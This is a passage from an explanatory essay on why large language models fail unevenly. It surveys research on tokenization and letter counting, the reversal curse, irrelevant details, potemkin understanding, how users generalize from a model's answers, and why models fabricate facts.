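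Averaging several answers reduces only the random part of the error. With o4-mini, averaging over *E* answers cut the variance to about 1/*E* and left the bias unchanged. Asking again would therefore help with model B but not model C. Most of the causes below produce errors like model C's, because they make the model fail on particular inputs.

### Letters inside tokens

An LLM receives text as tokens, not letters. If "strawberry" is split into the tokens "straw" and "berry", the model receives only the two numbers that identify them in its token list, and it can't read the number of r's from either. To count them, it has to use what it learned in training about how each token is spelled, then add up the r's across tokens.

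*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters on English words and on random strings of the same lengths, such as "xqfb". Across all the tasks, random text was easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons where the results reliably differed, the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliarity caused the errors. This is probably because a token holds about 3.2 characters of English but only 1.9 of a random string, so each token hides fewer letters from the model.

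When models stated the length of an English word without reasoning first, accuracy fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With reasoning, accuracy fell less, from 100% to 75%. These figures are weaker evidence about the effect of tokens, because words with more tokens also have more letters to count.

Tokens probably aren't the whole explanation. *CharBench* (2025) tested models on counting a given letter in a word, and found that accuracy depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the word was split into tokens. In *See the Text* (2025), giving a 3-billion-parameter model words as pictures instead of tokens raised its score on a similar task only from 58% to 64%.

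People make a related mistake when they proofread, because they take in familiar words whole, but they can go back and look at each letter. An LLM can do something similar by writing the word out one letter at a time, or it can use a program to count the letters.

The simplest letter tasks are now close to solved. Given four examples, Qwen3.5-27B stated the length of a string correctly 95.8% of the time. But when Larni and colleagues asked eight models for the text between two character positions in a document of a few hundred words, the best model got 6.75% right. They did not test the largest commercial models. A person would find this task tedious. A computer can do it with one line of code, so a model with access to tools should rarely fail.

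### The pull of probable text

Pre-training teaches a model which text is common, and this knowledge can override a rule the model should follow. In 2024 McCoy and colleagues showed this with shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". The same rule decodes every message, but the models of that time decoded probable sentences more accurately than improbable ones.

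Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. The probability of a message given the coded text is proportional to the probability of the coded text given the message, multiplied by the probability of the message. For a perfect decoder, only one message fits the code, so it doesn't matter how common that message is. An imperfect decoder leaves some doubt, so a more common message can end up more probable than the correct one. Suppose the message ends "the cat sat on the mut", and the coded letters favor "mut" over "mat" by 9 to 1. If "mat" is 1,000 times as common in that position, it is still about 111 times as likely as "mut" overall. A person skimming the decoded line might also read "mat", but someone decoding it letter by letter would write "mut".

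In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) measured the pull directly by giving models random letters and asking which of the 26 possible shifts had produced them. Random letters contain no evidence for any shift, so an unbiased model would give each shift a probability of 1/26, or 3.8%. For each string, they took the logarithm of each shift's probability relative to a reference shift. They then found the single set of values that best fitted all the strings, which here is close to a plain average, and converted it back into probabilities.

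Three small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families each strongly favoured some shifts over others, and the favourites differed between models. These may just be numbers that each model tends to produce in answer to any question. The experiment also didn't measure decoding errors or show whether the strongest models of 2026 still have this weakness.

### Facts learned in one direction

A model trained on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" may fail to answer "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) uses this example to explain the reversal curse, the failure to recall a fact in the reverse of its order in the training text. A simple explanation is that next-token prediction on this sentence trains the model to produce the mother's name after the son's, but not the son's name after the mother's.

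Experiments support this account. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that models in a controlled study learned how inverse relations work, as with "husband" and "wife". Their reversal failures came from the word order in training, and training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success on reversed facts from near zero to 50% by changing its training data.

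Even when such fixes work, the model may store the two directions separately rather than as one fact that it can use both ways. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found signs of this separate storage in models that had been successfully trained this way.

The problem has become much smaller in large models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original article up to the point where a fact appears. If the model could supply the fact, they counted it as stored and asked about it in both directions. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When it reasoned before answering, the gap fell from 9 points to 2.

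When the questions were multiple-choice, the reverse direction was no harder. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions but have trouble retrieving it in one. This is plausible but not certain, because a model can sometimes pick the right option by ruling out the others.

The nearest human experience is having a name on the tip of one's tongue. The person can't produce the name but recognises it at once in a list, and can often recover it by thinking of related things. In models trained to reason, reasoning likewise recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts that they had not stored. Calderon and colleagues do not claim that the underlying process is the same in models and people.

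The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still classes the reversal curse as a fundamental failure, which seems too strong for a model with a 2-point gap. A fact's obscurity now matters more. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages. Without reasoning, however, it could recall only 63.3% of the stored facts from rarely visited pages, compared with 84.6% of those from popular ones.

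### Wording and irrelevant details

An LLM computes its answer from every token in its input, so a change that means nothing to a person can alter the answer. Some kinds of change do this more often than others. Calderon and colleagues asked each question in two phrasings, one close to the Wikipedia text and one more natural. They found no significant effect of phrasing on recall in 104 statistical comparisons across 13 models. So for short factual questions, rewording matters less than the examples in essays and blog posts suggest.

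Irrelevant details cause more errors in LLMs than in people. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) describes a test that takes a simple statement such as "You have a cat and a dog" and adds a sentence about the probability that the animals have certain weights in grams, which doesn't change the number of animals. When the small model Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 got such problems wrong, it had given the added text far more attention than when it got them right. This is consistent with the detail misleading the model, though a model that was already failing for another reason might also attend to more of the text.

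*DAGGER* (2026) added irrelevant details to school maths problems in Bengali. Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set. Models trained to reason lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens as standard models. *BanglaMATH* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, much larger models, also used irrelevant details in their working and often reached wrong answers.

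Logic puzzles gave a different result in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), which hid a four-step deduction among irrelevant rules. Accuracy remained stable with 32 added rules for most of the open-weight models it tested, and several, including the small Qwen3.5-9B, still scored 100% with 128. DeepSeek-R1 14B, however, fell to 65% with 64 added rules.

The type of distractor probably explains much of the difference. In the Bengali problems, the worst distractors were extra quantities belonging to related people or things, which look like something the solver should use. An unrelated rule is easier to ignore. People can be misled in the same way, as in the example of the stove that doesn't heat the stew, and schoolchildren often try to use every number in a word problem. In 2026, this weakness varies between models, and neither size nor reasoning reliably removes it.

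### Long inputs

Long texts are harder for a model even when nothing in them is misleading. Within each attention head, the weights on all positions sum to 1, so adding other tokens leaves less weight for a useful one. Each weight is proportional to the exponential of a score. A token that scores 5 points above 1,000 others with equal scores gets 13% of the weight. With 100,000 others, it gets about 0.15%. Real models have many heads and can learn larger differences in score, so length makes it harder to focus on the useful token but doesn't set a fixed limit. A person who reads a long report also loses track of parts of it, but can usually remember roughly where to look.

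Evidence on recent models is mixed. The models that handled 128 irrelevant rules show that a crowded prompt need not cause errors, though 128 rules fill little of a 400,000-token window. Models did much worse with longer text in the character-position test, where they could measure a single word almost perfectly but could hardly ever find a position in a document. But that test combines length with the token problem, so it is weak evidence about ordinary reading. Barolo's warning about text in the middle of the window is still sensible advice for anyone who pastes in a long document.

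### Corrections that do not last

Correcting an LLM changes the text in its context window but not its parameters. The correction can improve the rest of that conversation, but in a new one the model starts from the same parameters and may repeat the mistake. Some products save notes and insert them into later conversations, which helps only if the software saves the right note and retrieves it at the right time.

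*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, August 2026) still lists learning from experience among the gaps between models and people. Current models need retraining on large datasets to absorb new information, whereas a teenager learns to drive in about a dozen hours. People don't learn from every mistake either. Studdiford and Lupyan's participants tended to repeat their errors, but nobody had told them they were wrong. The closest human parallel to an LLM is a patient with amnesia, who can follow a correction during a conversation but forgets it by the next day.

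### Training on what can be graded

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards favours mathematics and code over tasks such as judging whether a plan suits the person who asked for it. Mineault and colleagues argue more broadly that models improve where data and tests are plentiful, and lag in abilities that leave few traces in text, such as noticing one's own mistakes. They call these abilities "cognitive dark matter".

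The evidence comes from the 37 benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported when launching Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Nearly all tested skills such as planning and logical reasoning, and very few tested flexibility or social understanding. GPT-5.2 sorted the benchmarks by skill, and published tests are only indirect evidence about training. Students who prepare only for an exam show a similar pattern, though most students also learn a good deal that no exam covers.

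In their main example, they asked GPT-5.1 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, ten times each, for a web page where users could practise three checkmate-in-one positions. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, including a board with draggable pieces. But none could do the whole task reliably, most often because the positions were invalid. In one, it was White's turn while Black was in check, which the rules do not allow.

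The example fits the theory less well than it seems to, because a program can easily check a chess position, and the researchers used one. The models could also have tested their positions but didn't. The failure looks more like a missing step in a long task than a skill that nobody could grade.

LLMs often omit something that a task requires. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, used an LLM to classify about 7,000 failures by 83 models into 17 types. These omissions were the second most common type, after errors of logic.

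### A small network with known rules

Researchers studying a commercial LLM rarely know which intermediate steps a task needs or whether the model has learned them. Tsiokos (2026) avoided this difficulty in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* by training networks of about 40,000 parameters on an artificial game.

Each board in the game has five slots that hold weights, but only the total weight in slot 1 matters. The board is low if that total is 12 or less, high if it is 24 or more, and neutral otherwise. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the next board is low with probability 1/2, neutral with probability 1/4, and high with probability 1/4. When the switch is on, the probabilities for low and high are swapped. The network receives the boards in sequence and learns to predict the category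 of the next one.

Its average error was at most 0.0003 bits, far below the pass mark of 0.01. But on sequences that Tsiokos built to test it, its worst predictions were off by about 0.25, the full difference between the switch being on and off. A later set of networks misread 473 boards, 433 of which had a slot-1 total within one unit of a cutoff. Such boards make up under 4% of all possible boards, but they come up in roughly a fifth of rounds, because the game draws the category first and nearly half of all high boards are close to a cutoff. The networks therefore had frequent practice with these boards but still misread some of them.

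The networks learned mainly what they needed to make the predictions. After training, a simple readout of their internal activity recovered the total in slot 1 on 97% to 98% of boards. For the other slots, the readout's accuracy had fallen from about 30% to between 5% and 10%.

Further experiments showed that the networks could fail even with the right information. When Tsiokos supplied the exact totals as plain numbers, the networks misread between 10 and 317 boards, compared with at most 2 when each possible value had a separate input. Skills were also easy to damage. One component could add up all 1,555 possible sequences of weights in a slot, but after one more training step aimed only at the predictions, three copies of it got 393, 5 and 518 right.

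This study is a preprint by one author and uses a toy task with three training runs per condition. Of the 42 failing sequences that Tsiokos examined in detail, 19 remain unexplained. The study shows that a network's ability can be uneven because it learns an intermediate step only roughly, even without tokens, human text or gaps in the training data. It cannot show that LLMs fail for the same reasons.

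### How people lapse and recover

People fail at easy tasks for other reasons. They get tired or bored, especially when they have to watch for something that rarely happens. They also hold little in mind at once, so someone multiplying 47 by 86 without paper may lose a digit halfway through. An LLM does not get tired, because its parameters are the same for the thousandth question as for the first, and its context window holds far more than a person can keep in mind. Its errors may grow more random as its reasoning gets longer, but starting a new conversation removes that effect.

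Mineault and colleagues argue that people make up for their lapses by noticing problems and changing their approach. A novice programmer might struggle to make the chess pieces draggable, but would at least try the finished page and see that the puzzles didn't work. The researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, repeated feedback on its faulty positions. It kept using the same approach, even though it had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions.

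They also looked for this difference in success rates on long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and failures are never repaired, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time. To test whether models do better, they used data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. They divided the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time by the length at which it succeeds half the time. Without repair, this ratio would be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32. The measured ratio is about 0.2 for models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people.

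A lower ratio means that success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. On the researchers' curves, if a task is ten times as long as one that a solver completes half the time, the solver would complete it about 0.1% of the time without repair, compared with about 4% for recent models and 20% for people. The task length at which models succeed half the time rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Claude Mythos, but the shape of the curve hardly changed.

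These curves don't prove that people recover better. A group of experts and beginners would also show a slow decline even if nobody ever repaired a mistake, because the experts would still finish long tasks that the beginners couldn't. The human curve is also based on only two points. The chess sessions are more direct evidence of a failure to change course, but they cover only one task, and the researchers expect that later models may fix the problem.

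### How quickly a weakness can date

Handwriting and speech recognition took close to 20 years to get from the first benchmarks to human-level scores. According to Mineault and colleagues, models reached the ceiling on recent tests of language and advanced reasoning in about two years. OpenAI's launch tests for GPT-4 in 2023 included several tests of skills that models have since mastered. By late 2025, developers had almost stopped including such tests in model launches, apparently because they now take those skills for granted.

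Published findings can become outdated just as fast. The chess test used models older than Claude Mythos, which the same paper covers, so its results don't show whether the newest models still produce invalid positions.

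## What correct answers show about ability

When a student answers all 20 questions on an exam correctly, the examiner concludes that the student could answer thousands more. People may draw the same conclusion about an LLM from its benchmark score, but this is riskier because LLMs' abilities are uneven.

### Why a short exam works for people

Social scientists use the word "construct" for something that can't be measured directly the way height can. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats an LLM's capabilities as constructs and test scores as imperfect signs of them. If two tests both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and the two sets of scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on history trivia. If maths and history scores correlate just as strongly, the maths tests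 may measure only how good models are at benchmarks in general.

A few questions can be enough to show whether a person understands something, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5. All of this person's haiku will be wrong in the same way, so one or two are enough to reveal the mistake. Examiners know the common mistakes and write questions that catch them.

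*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, explains why people look for more than a record of right answers. Someone who understands a subject has a mental model of how its parts connect, and so will probably cope with new cases. Knowing who understands a subject helps others decide whom to trust and learn from. The paper acknowledges that a person can get a perfect exam score and still lack understanding, so inferring understanding from correct answers can be a mistake even with people.

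### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis and colleagues formalize this reasoning. *X* is the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that marks each piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f\**, and *F_h* is the set of interpretations that people hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* such that any *f* in *F_h* that agrees with *f\** on all of *S* must be *f\**. A person who answers every keystone question correctly therefore has the correct interpretation.

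Leap years are a simple example. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. Suppose everyone who gets this wrong believes one of three things: that every fourth year is a leap year, that no century year is, or that century years are leap years unless they are divisible by 400.

| Year | Correct rule | Every fourth year | No century years | Exception reversed | No years ending in 6 |
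|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| 2000 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| 2016 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2024 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Asking whether 1900 was a leap year catches people who count every fourth year and people who reverse the exception for century years. Asking about 2000 catches people who exclude all century years, so a test needs both questions. Asking people about 2016 is pointless because everyone gets it right.

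The last column shows a misreading that no person is likely to have. It follows the correct rule except that years ending in 6 never count, so it passes the exam but gets 2016 wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues say that an LLM has "potemkin understanding" if its interpretation agrees with *f\** on a whole keystone but differs from it elsewhere. Each question it gets wrong, such as 2016, is a potemkin. The name comes from Potemkin villages, fake fronts built to look like real settlements.

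Adding 2016 to the exam would catch this misreading but not one that rejects years ending in 8. If any misreading were possible, 100 years left off the exam would allow 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 wrong interpretations that still passed. Real models are unlikely to be that arbitrary, since they learn from human text. A human exam is a valid test of LLMs if they misread questions only in ways that people do. Experiments are needed to find out whether that is the case.

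A model that gets 95% on a benchmark of randomly sampled exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source. It is less certain that the model can do the other things a person with that score could do.

### Defining a concept and using it

In their first procedure, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL 72B. They gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time.

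The models then had to use the concepts by classifying examples as fitting or not, generating new examples under extra conditions, and editing examples so that they fitted or stopped fitting. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. When it then completed a poem, it offered "soft" as a rhyme for "out". When asked separately, it recognised that the two words don't rhyme.

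The "potemkin rate" is the share of answers a model gets wrong after correctly defining the concept. For classification, where guessing gets half the answers right, the researchers doubled the rate so that guessing would score 1. The table shows the rates without the doubling, averaged across the seven models.

| Subject | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing |
|---|---|---|---|
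| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The second procedure needs no human graders. A model first answers a question from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions on 57 subjects. If it answers correctly, it writes and answers five related questions, then grades each answer in response to a separate prompt. It also grades versions of the answers in which it has planted a subtle error, in case it approves everything. The grade differed from the expected one 31% of the time, which the paper doubles to 0.62. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then marked that answer wrong.

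The researchers call this rate a lower bound because any disagreement means that the answer or the grade was wrong, and the rate doesn't count wrong answers that the model approves. This reasoning assumes that every disagreement comes from a misunderstanding. But the researchers instructed the model to accept an answer only if its reasoning was completely correct, so it could reject a right answer for a poor explanation. Some of the subtle errors may also have left the answer acceptable.

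Another test distinguishes models that consistently misinterpret a concept from models that contradict themselves. Nine models wrote examples and non-examples of the 32 concepts and later judged their own work. They contradicted themselves 11% of the time overall. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o, about 6% for DeepSeek-V3, and 2% or less for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Although R1 was more consistent than V3, it got 52% of the editing tasks wrong, compared with 36% for V3.

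### Problems with the scores

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger. The doubling has a sensible purpose, but a reader could easily take the overall classification rate of 0.55 to mean that 55% of the answers were wrong, when about 27% were. The post also mistakenly halves the generation and editing rates, which the researchers had not doubled. The overall error rate on those tasks is about 40%.

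A more serious problem is that some tasks test more than the concept. In the game theory tasks, a model might have to write a 3-by-3 table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where no player can gain without another losing). A model could know what Pareto-optimal means and still fail to find such a table. One condition seems impossible to meet, because two players who choose the same strategy in a symmetric game get the same payoff, but the instructions could require every payoff to be different. This conflict affects only one of the 32 concepts, so it explains little of the overall rate.

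The task of classifying psychological biases has a different weakness. The examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists. Some answers marked wrong may be reasonable disagreements about a stranger's state of mind.

A single correct definition is also limited evidence of understanding. To see whether a longer test would help, Mancoridis and colleagues also required up to four correct classifications. They then counted a concept as understood if the model answered ten more questions about it correctly. The average share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 to 0.40, which they describe as a modest gain. But ten out of ten is a strict standard. A model that gets each question right 85% of the time, with independent errors, passes with probability 0.85¹⁰, or 20%. At 91%, it passes 39%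 of the time. These low scores are therefore compatible with fairly high accuracy on each question.

### Later models

Two studies from 2026 look for the same gap in newer models. *PotARCin* (2026) tests for it with coloured-grid puzzles like those in LeGris and colleagues' study. The model has to write the hidden rule as a working program. This is a much harder keystone than a textbook definition because the model can't have memorised it. The model then classifies, generates and inverts examples of the same rule.

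The study tested five models. When the program was correct but another answer was wrong, that answer matched the program in only 21.1% of cases on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and in 17.1% of a smaller number of cases on a second set of puzzles. Agreement was almost bound to be low, because a correct rule should rarely produce a wrong answer. Still, these cases show that the models wrote down the right rule and then departed from it, rather than consistently following a wrong one.

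In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), three models worked out the laws of an invented world where force equals mass times velocity. One model failed two of its five trials because it stated a rule correctly and then dropped or distorted it when rewriting the rules for use. GPT-5.5 got the content right in all five trials but organised its rules badly in three. The trials show that a model can still state a rule correctly and then fail to carry it over, but there were too few to show how common this is.

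### What people infer from one answer

Most users see a few of a model's answers and guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern behind these guesses the human generalization function. They write it as *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), the probability a person assigns to model *f* answering question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to question *x′*.

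To measure it, they asked people online how likely an unnamed LLM was to get a question right. They then showed each person how an LLM had answered a different question and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements. The questions came from 79 tasks, made up of the 57 MMLU subjects and 22 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection designed to be difficult for LLMs.

For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. For example, a correct answer about a sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and over seven rounds they mostly chose pairs that it predicted would. On 492 new pairs, BERT predicted whether people would revise their estimate with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a baseline that used only whether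 the first answer was correct. So people generalize in fairly predictable ways. BERT also predicted that wrong answers would change people's minds more often than right ones.

Models don't always meet these expectations. Llama 2 70B, from 2023, correctly worked out which position a football player held after some swaps, then failed a nearly identical problem. People who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would solve the second problem.

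A better model can lead to worse results when users overestimate what it can do. In the researchers' example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. A user who judges the first model correctly gives it only the arithmetic questions and gets no errors. A user who assumes the second model can do all of maths gives it all 300 questions and gets 100 wrong answers. The second model still gives 100 more right answers than the first, so its user is worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

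To test real models for this, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's answers. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *b* is the person's belief that the answer will be right, the score is *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*), divided by the highest score possible. The weight α reflects how much harm comes from trusting a wrong answer. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 means a threshold of 50% and α = 99 means 99%.

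GPT-4 had the best score of eight models from 2023 at the 50% threshold (0.569) but the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379), below the much weaker Alpaca 7B (0.392). At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. These scores mean that people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed, and Alpaca about a 61% chance on its own failures. A model also gets no credit for failing less often, because its score is divided by the highest possible score.

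The result shows that GPT-4's failures were no easier to foresee than a weak model's, but not that relying on GPT-4 would do more harm. The beliefs were also BERT's estimates for 500 sampled pairs of questions rather than decisions people made, and a difference of 0.013 may be due to chance.

### Learning where a model is reliable

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans works out what a regular user could learn from seeing many answers. In his setup, tasks lie along a line, and the model has the exact answer at scattered points and interpolates between them. At distance *d* into a gap of length *X* between two such points, its expected squared error is *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*, which is zero at both ends, *X*/4 in the middle and *X*/6 on average.

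Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the crossing on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A benchmark with one question per span would give short and long spans equal weight, which would make the model look more reliable than it is. Doubling the number of supports halves every span, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer ones.

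Suppose that relying on the model for a task is worth 1 − σ²/*q*, where σ² is the expected squared error and *q* is the largest σ² the user can accept. Let *q* be 1. The average σ² on the bridge is 6.8/6, or 1.13, which exceeds *q*, so a user who must rely on the model for every task or none should not use it. A user who knew σ² at each point would rely on the model across the short spans and for 1.17 metres at each end of the long ones. These stretches cover 43% of all tasks, and the user would benefit overall.

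Real users can't see the error, so they must estimate it from experience. In Gans's model, they try a task, check the result imperfectly, and adjust their estimates for similar tasks. If they always test the task they are least sure about, their greatest remaining uncertainty after *t* tests eventually falls to at most about 4σ_n²γ_t/*t*. Here σ_n² is the noise in their checks, and γ_t is the most information *t* tests could reveal.

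Learning takes longer when tasks can differ in more ways. If reliability changes abruptly between similar tasks (a Matérn smoothness of 1/2), this limit on uncertainty shrinks roughly as *t* to the power −1/(*d* + 1), where *d* is now the number of ways in which tasks can differ. Halving it takes 4 times as many tests when *d* is 1 and 64 times as many when *d* is 5. It fits common sense that someone who uses one fixed template will learn its limits sooner than someone who asks about everything. Gans calls the result a "speed limit", but it is an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, so learning could be faster.

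Cautious users also avoid tasks they believe are unsafe, so they never find out when those tasks become safe. Someone who stopped asking LLMs to count letters in 2023 wouldn't notice that newer models had improved. Gans's proof assumes that a new version is never worse at any task. In practice, some new versions are worse at some tasks. For example, Claude Opus 4 beat its successor on Redwood Research's multi-step questions. Old experience can therefore make a user too trusting as well as too cautious.

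This theory has no data behind it and relies on users judging well which tasks are similar. Vafa and colleagues' examples show how users can misjudge this. A user who has checked a model on 2012, 2020 and 2024 will feel sure about 2016, but a model that rejects years ending in 6 will get it wrong.

### When people misapply a rule they know

Mancoridis and colleagues claim that no human would give GPT-4o's combination of answers about rhymes. This is too strong as a general claim about people. The LessWrong post points out that students memorise definitions they can't use. Almost anyone could explain that a stove heats only what is on it, but hardly any of Studdiford and Lupyan's participants applied this to the stew.

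The researchers give examples of errors they think people who understand the concept wouldn't make, but they didn't test people on the same tasks. This omission is common. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of LLM benchmarks, 146 papers included human results for comparison and 305 didn't.

People also make slips. Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a person knows, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. Someone who understands leap years might get 2016 wrong when tired and correct it on a second look. An examiner would treat that as a lapse in performance. The definition of a potemkin doesn't exclude such lapses, because a single wrong answer means that *f* differs from *f\**.

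Some LLM errors also look more like failures of performance than of competence, such as the errors models made in Redwood Research's test when they had no room to write out their steps. One way to tell the two apart is to ask the question several times and let the model work through it and check its answer. An error that persists is better evidence that the model lacks the competence.

Both people and LLMs can state a rule and misapply it, but a correct statement is probably stronger evidence of ability when it comes from a person. Suppose a student and a model can each use 60 of 100 concepts. The student correctly defines 54 of those 60 and 8 of the other 40, so a correct definition raises the chance that the student can use the concept from 60% to 54/62, or 87%. The model correctly defines 57 of its 60 and 37 of the other 40, so a correct definition raises the chance only to 57/94, or 61%.

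The numbers in this example are invented, but its model defines 94 of 100 concepts correctly, about the same share as the real models did. When a model can define nearly every concept, its definitions are little help in telling which ones it can use. Without human results, we don't know how much more helpful people's definitions of these concepts would be. Counting the syllables in a few of an LLM's haiku is a better way to find out whether it can write them correctly than asking it what a haiku is.

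## Fabricated facts and misplaced confidence

A model can get a question wrong by misapplying something it has learned, as with the leap years. It can also invent an answer when it hasn't learned the relevant fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. DeepSeek-R1 answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout gave two other titles, dated 2002 and 2007. All three titles and years were wrong. The dissertation dates from 2001.

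### An invented dissertation

Most writers call such answers hallucinations. In medicine, as Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, points out, that word means a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and no model saw or heard the Harvard dissertation. "Fabrication" describes the citation itself, which is specific, plausible and unsupported, and leaves open what produced it. A person might give the same citation for quite different reasons:

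- A liar knows that the dissertation doesn't exist and wants the reader to think it does.
- Someone making an honest mistake believes the citation, perhaps after copying the wrong line from a library catalogue.
- Someone indifferent to the truth needs one more entry for a bibliography, writes one that looks right and doesn't care whether it exists. Philosophers call this bullshit.
- A patient who confabulates, usually after brain damage, has a gap in memory and fills it with a false recollection of having read the dissertation. The patient means no deceit.

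None of these fits the LLM exactly. Nothing in the exchange suggests an intention to deceive, so calling the answer a lie would go too far. An honest mistake usually has a source that someone can trace and correct, but here there is no catalogue entry to find. In confabulation, as in the model's answer, plausible content fills a gap, though the patient is telling a story about a life, while the model assembles its answer from patterns in text. Indifference fits a training process that rewards plausible text. It fits less well if something inside the model distinguishes answers that are probably right from those that are probably wrong, and researchers have found such signals.

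### Facts that appear once

A language model can predict facts that follow a pattern or come up often, but most people's birthdays do neither. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays to estimate how many errors to expect from a model after pre-training, even if every sentence in its training text is true.

Suppose a model's training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same kind of text will be about people whose birthdays weren't in the training text. The model can't work out those dates from anything else, so if it answers, it will almost always give one of the 364 wrong dates. Its error rate on birthdays should therefore be at least about 20%.

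The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a mixture of half true statements and half random errors, and classify a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when writing is at least twice this classifier's error rate, minus two corrections. One is the number of valid answers divided by *E*, which is tiny for birthdays. The other, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text at that cutoff. For facts without a pattern, this leads to

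error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *s* is the share of training statements whose subject appears once and *N* is the number of statements. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. With *s* = 20%, *E* = 364 and *N* = 100 million, it comes to 18% minus δ.

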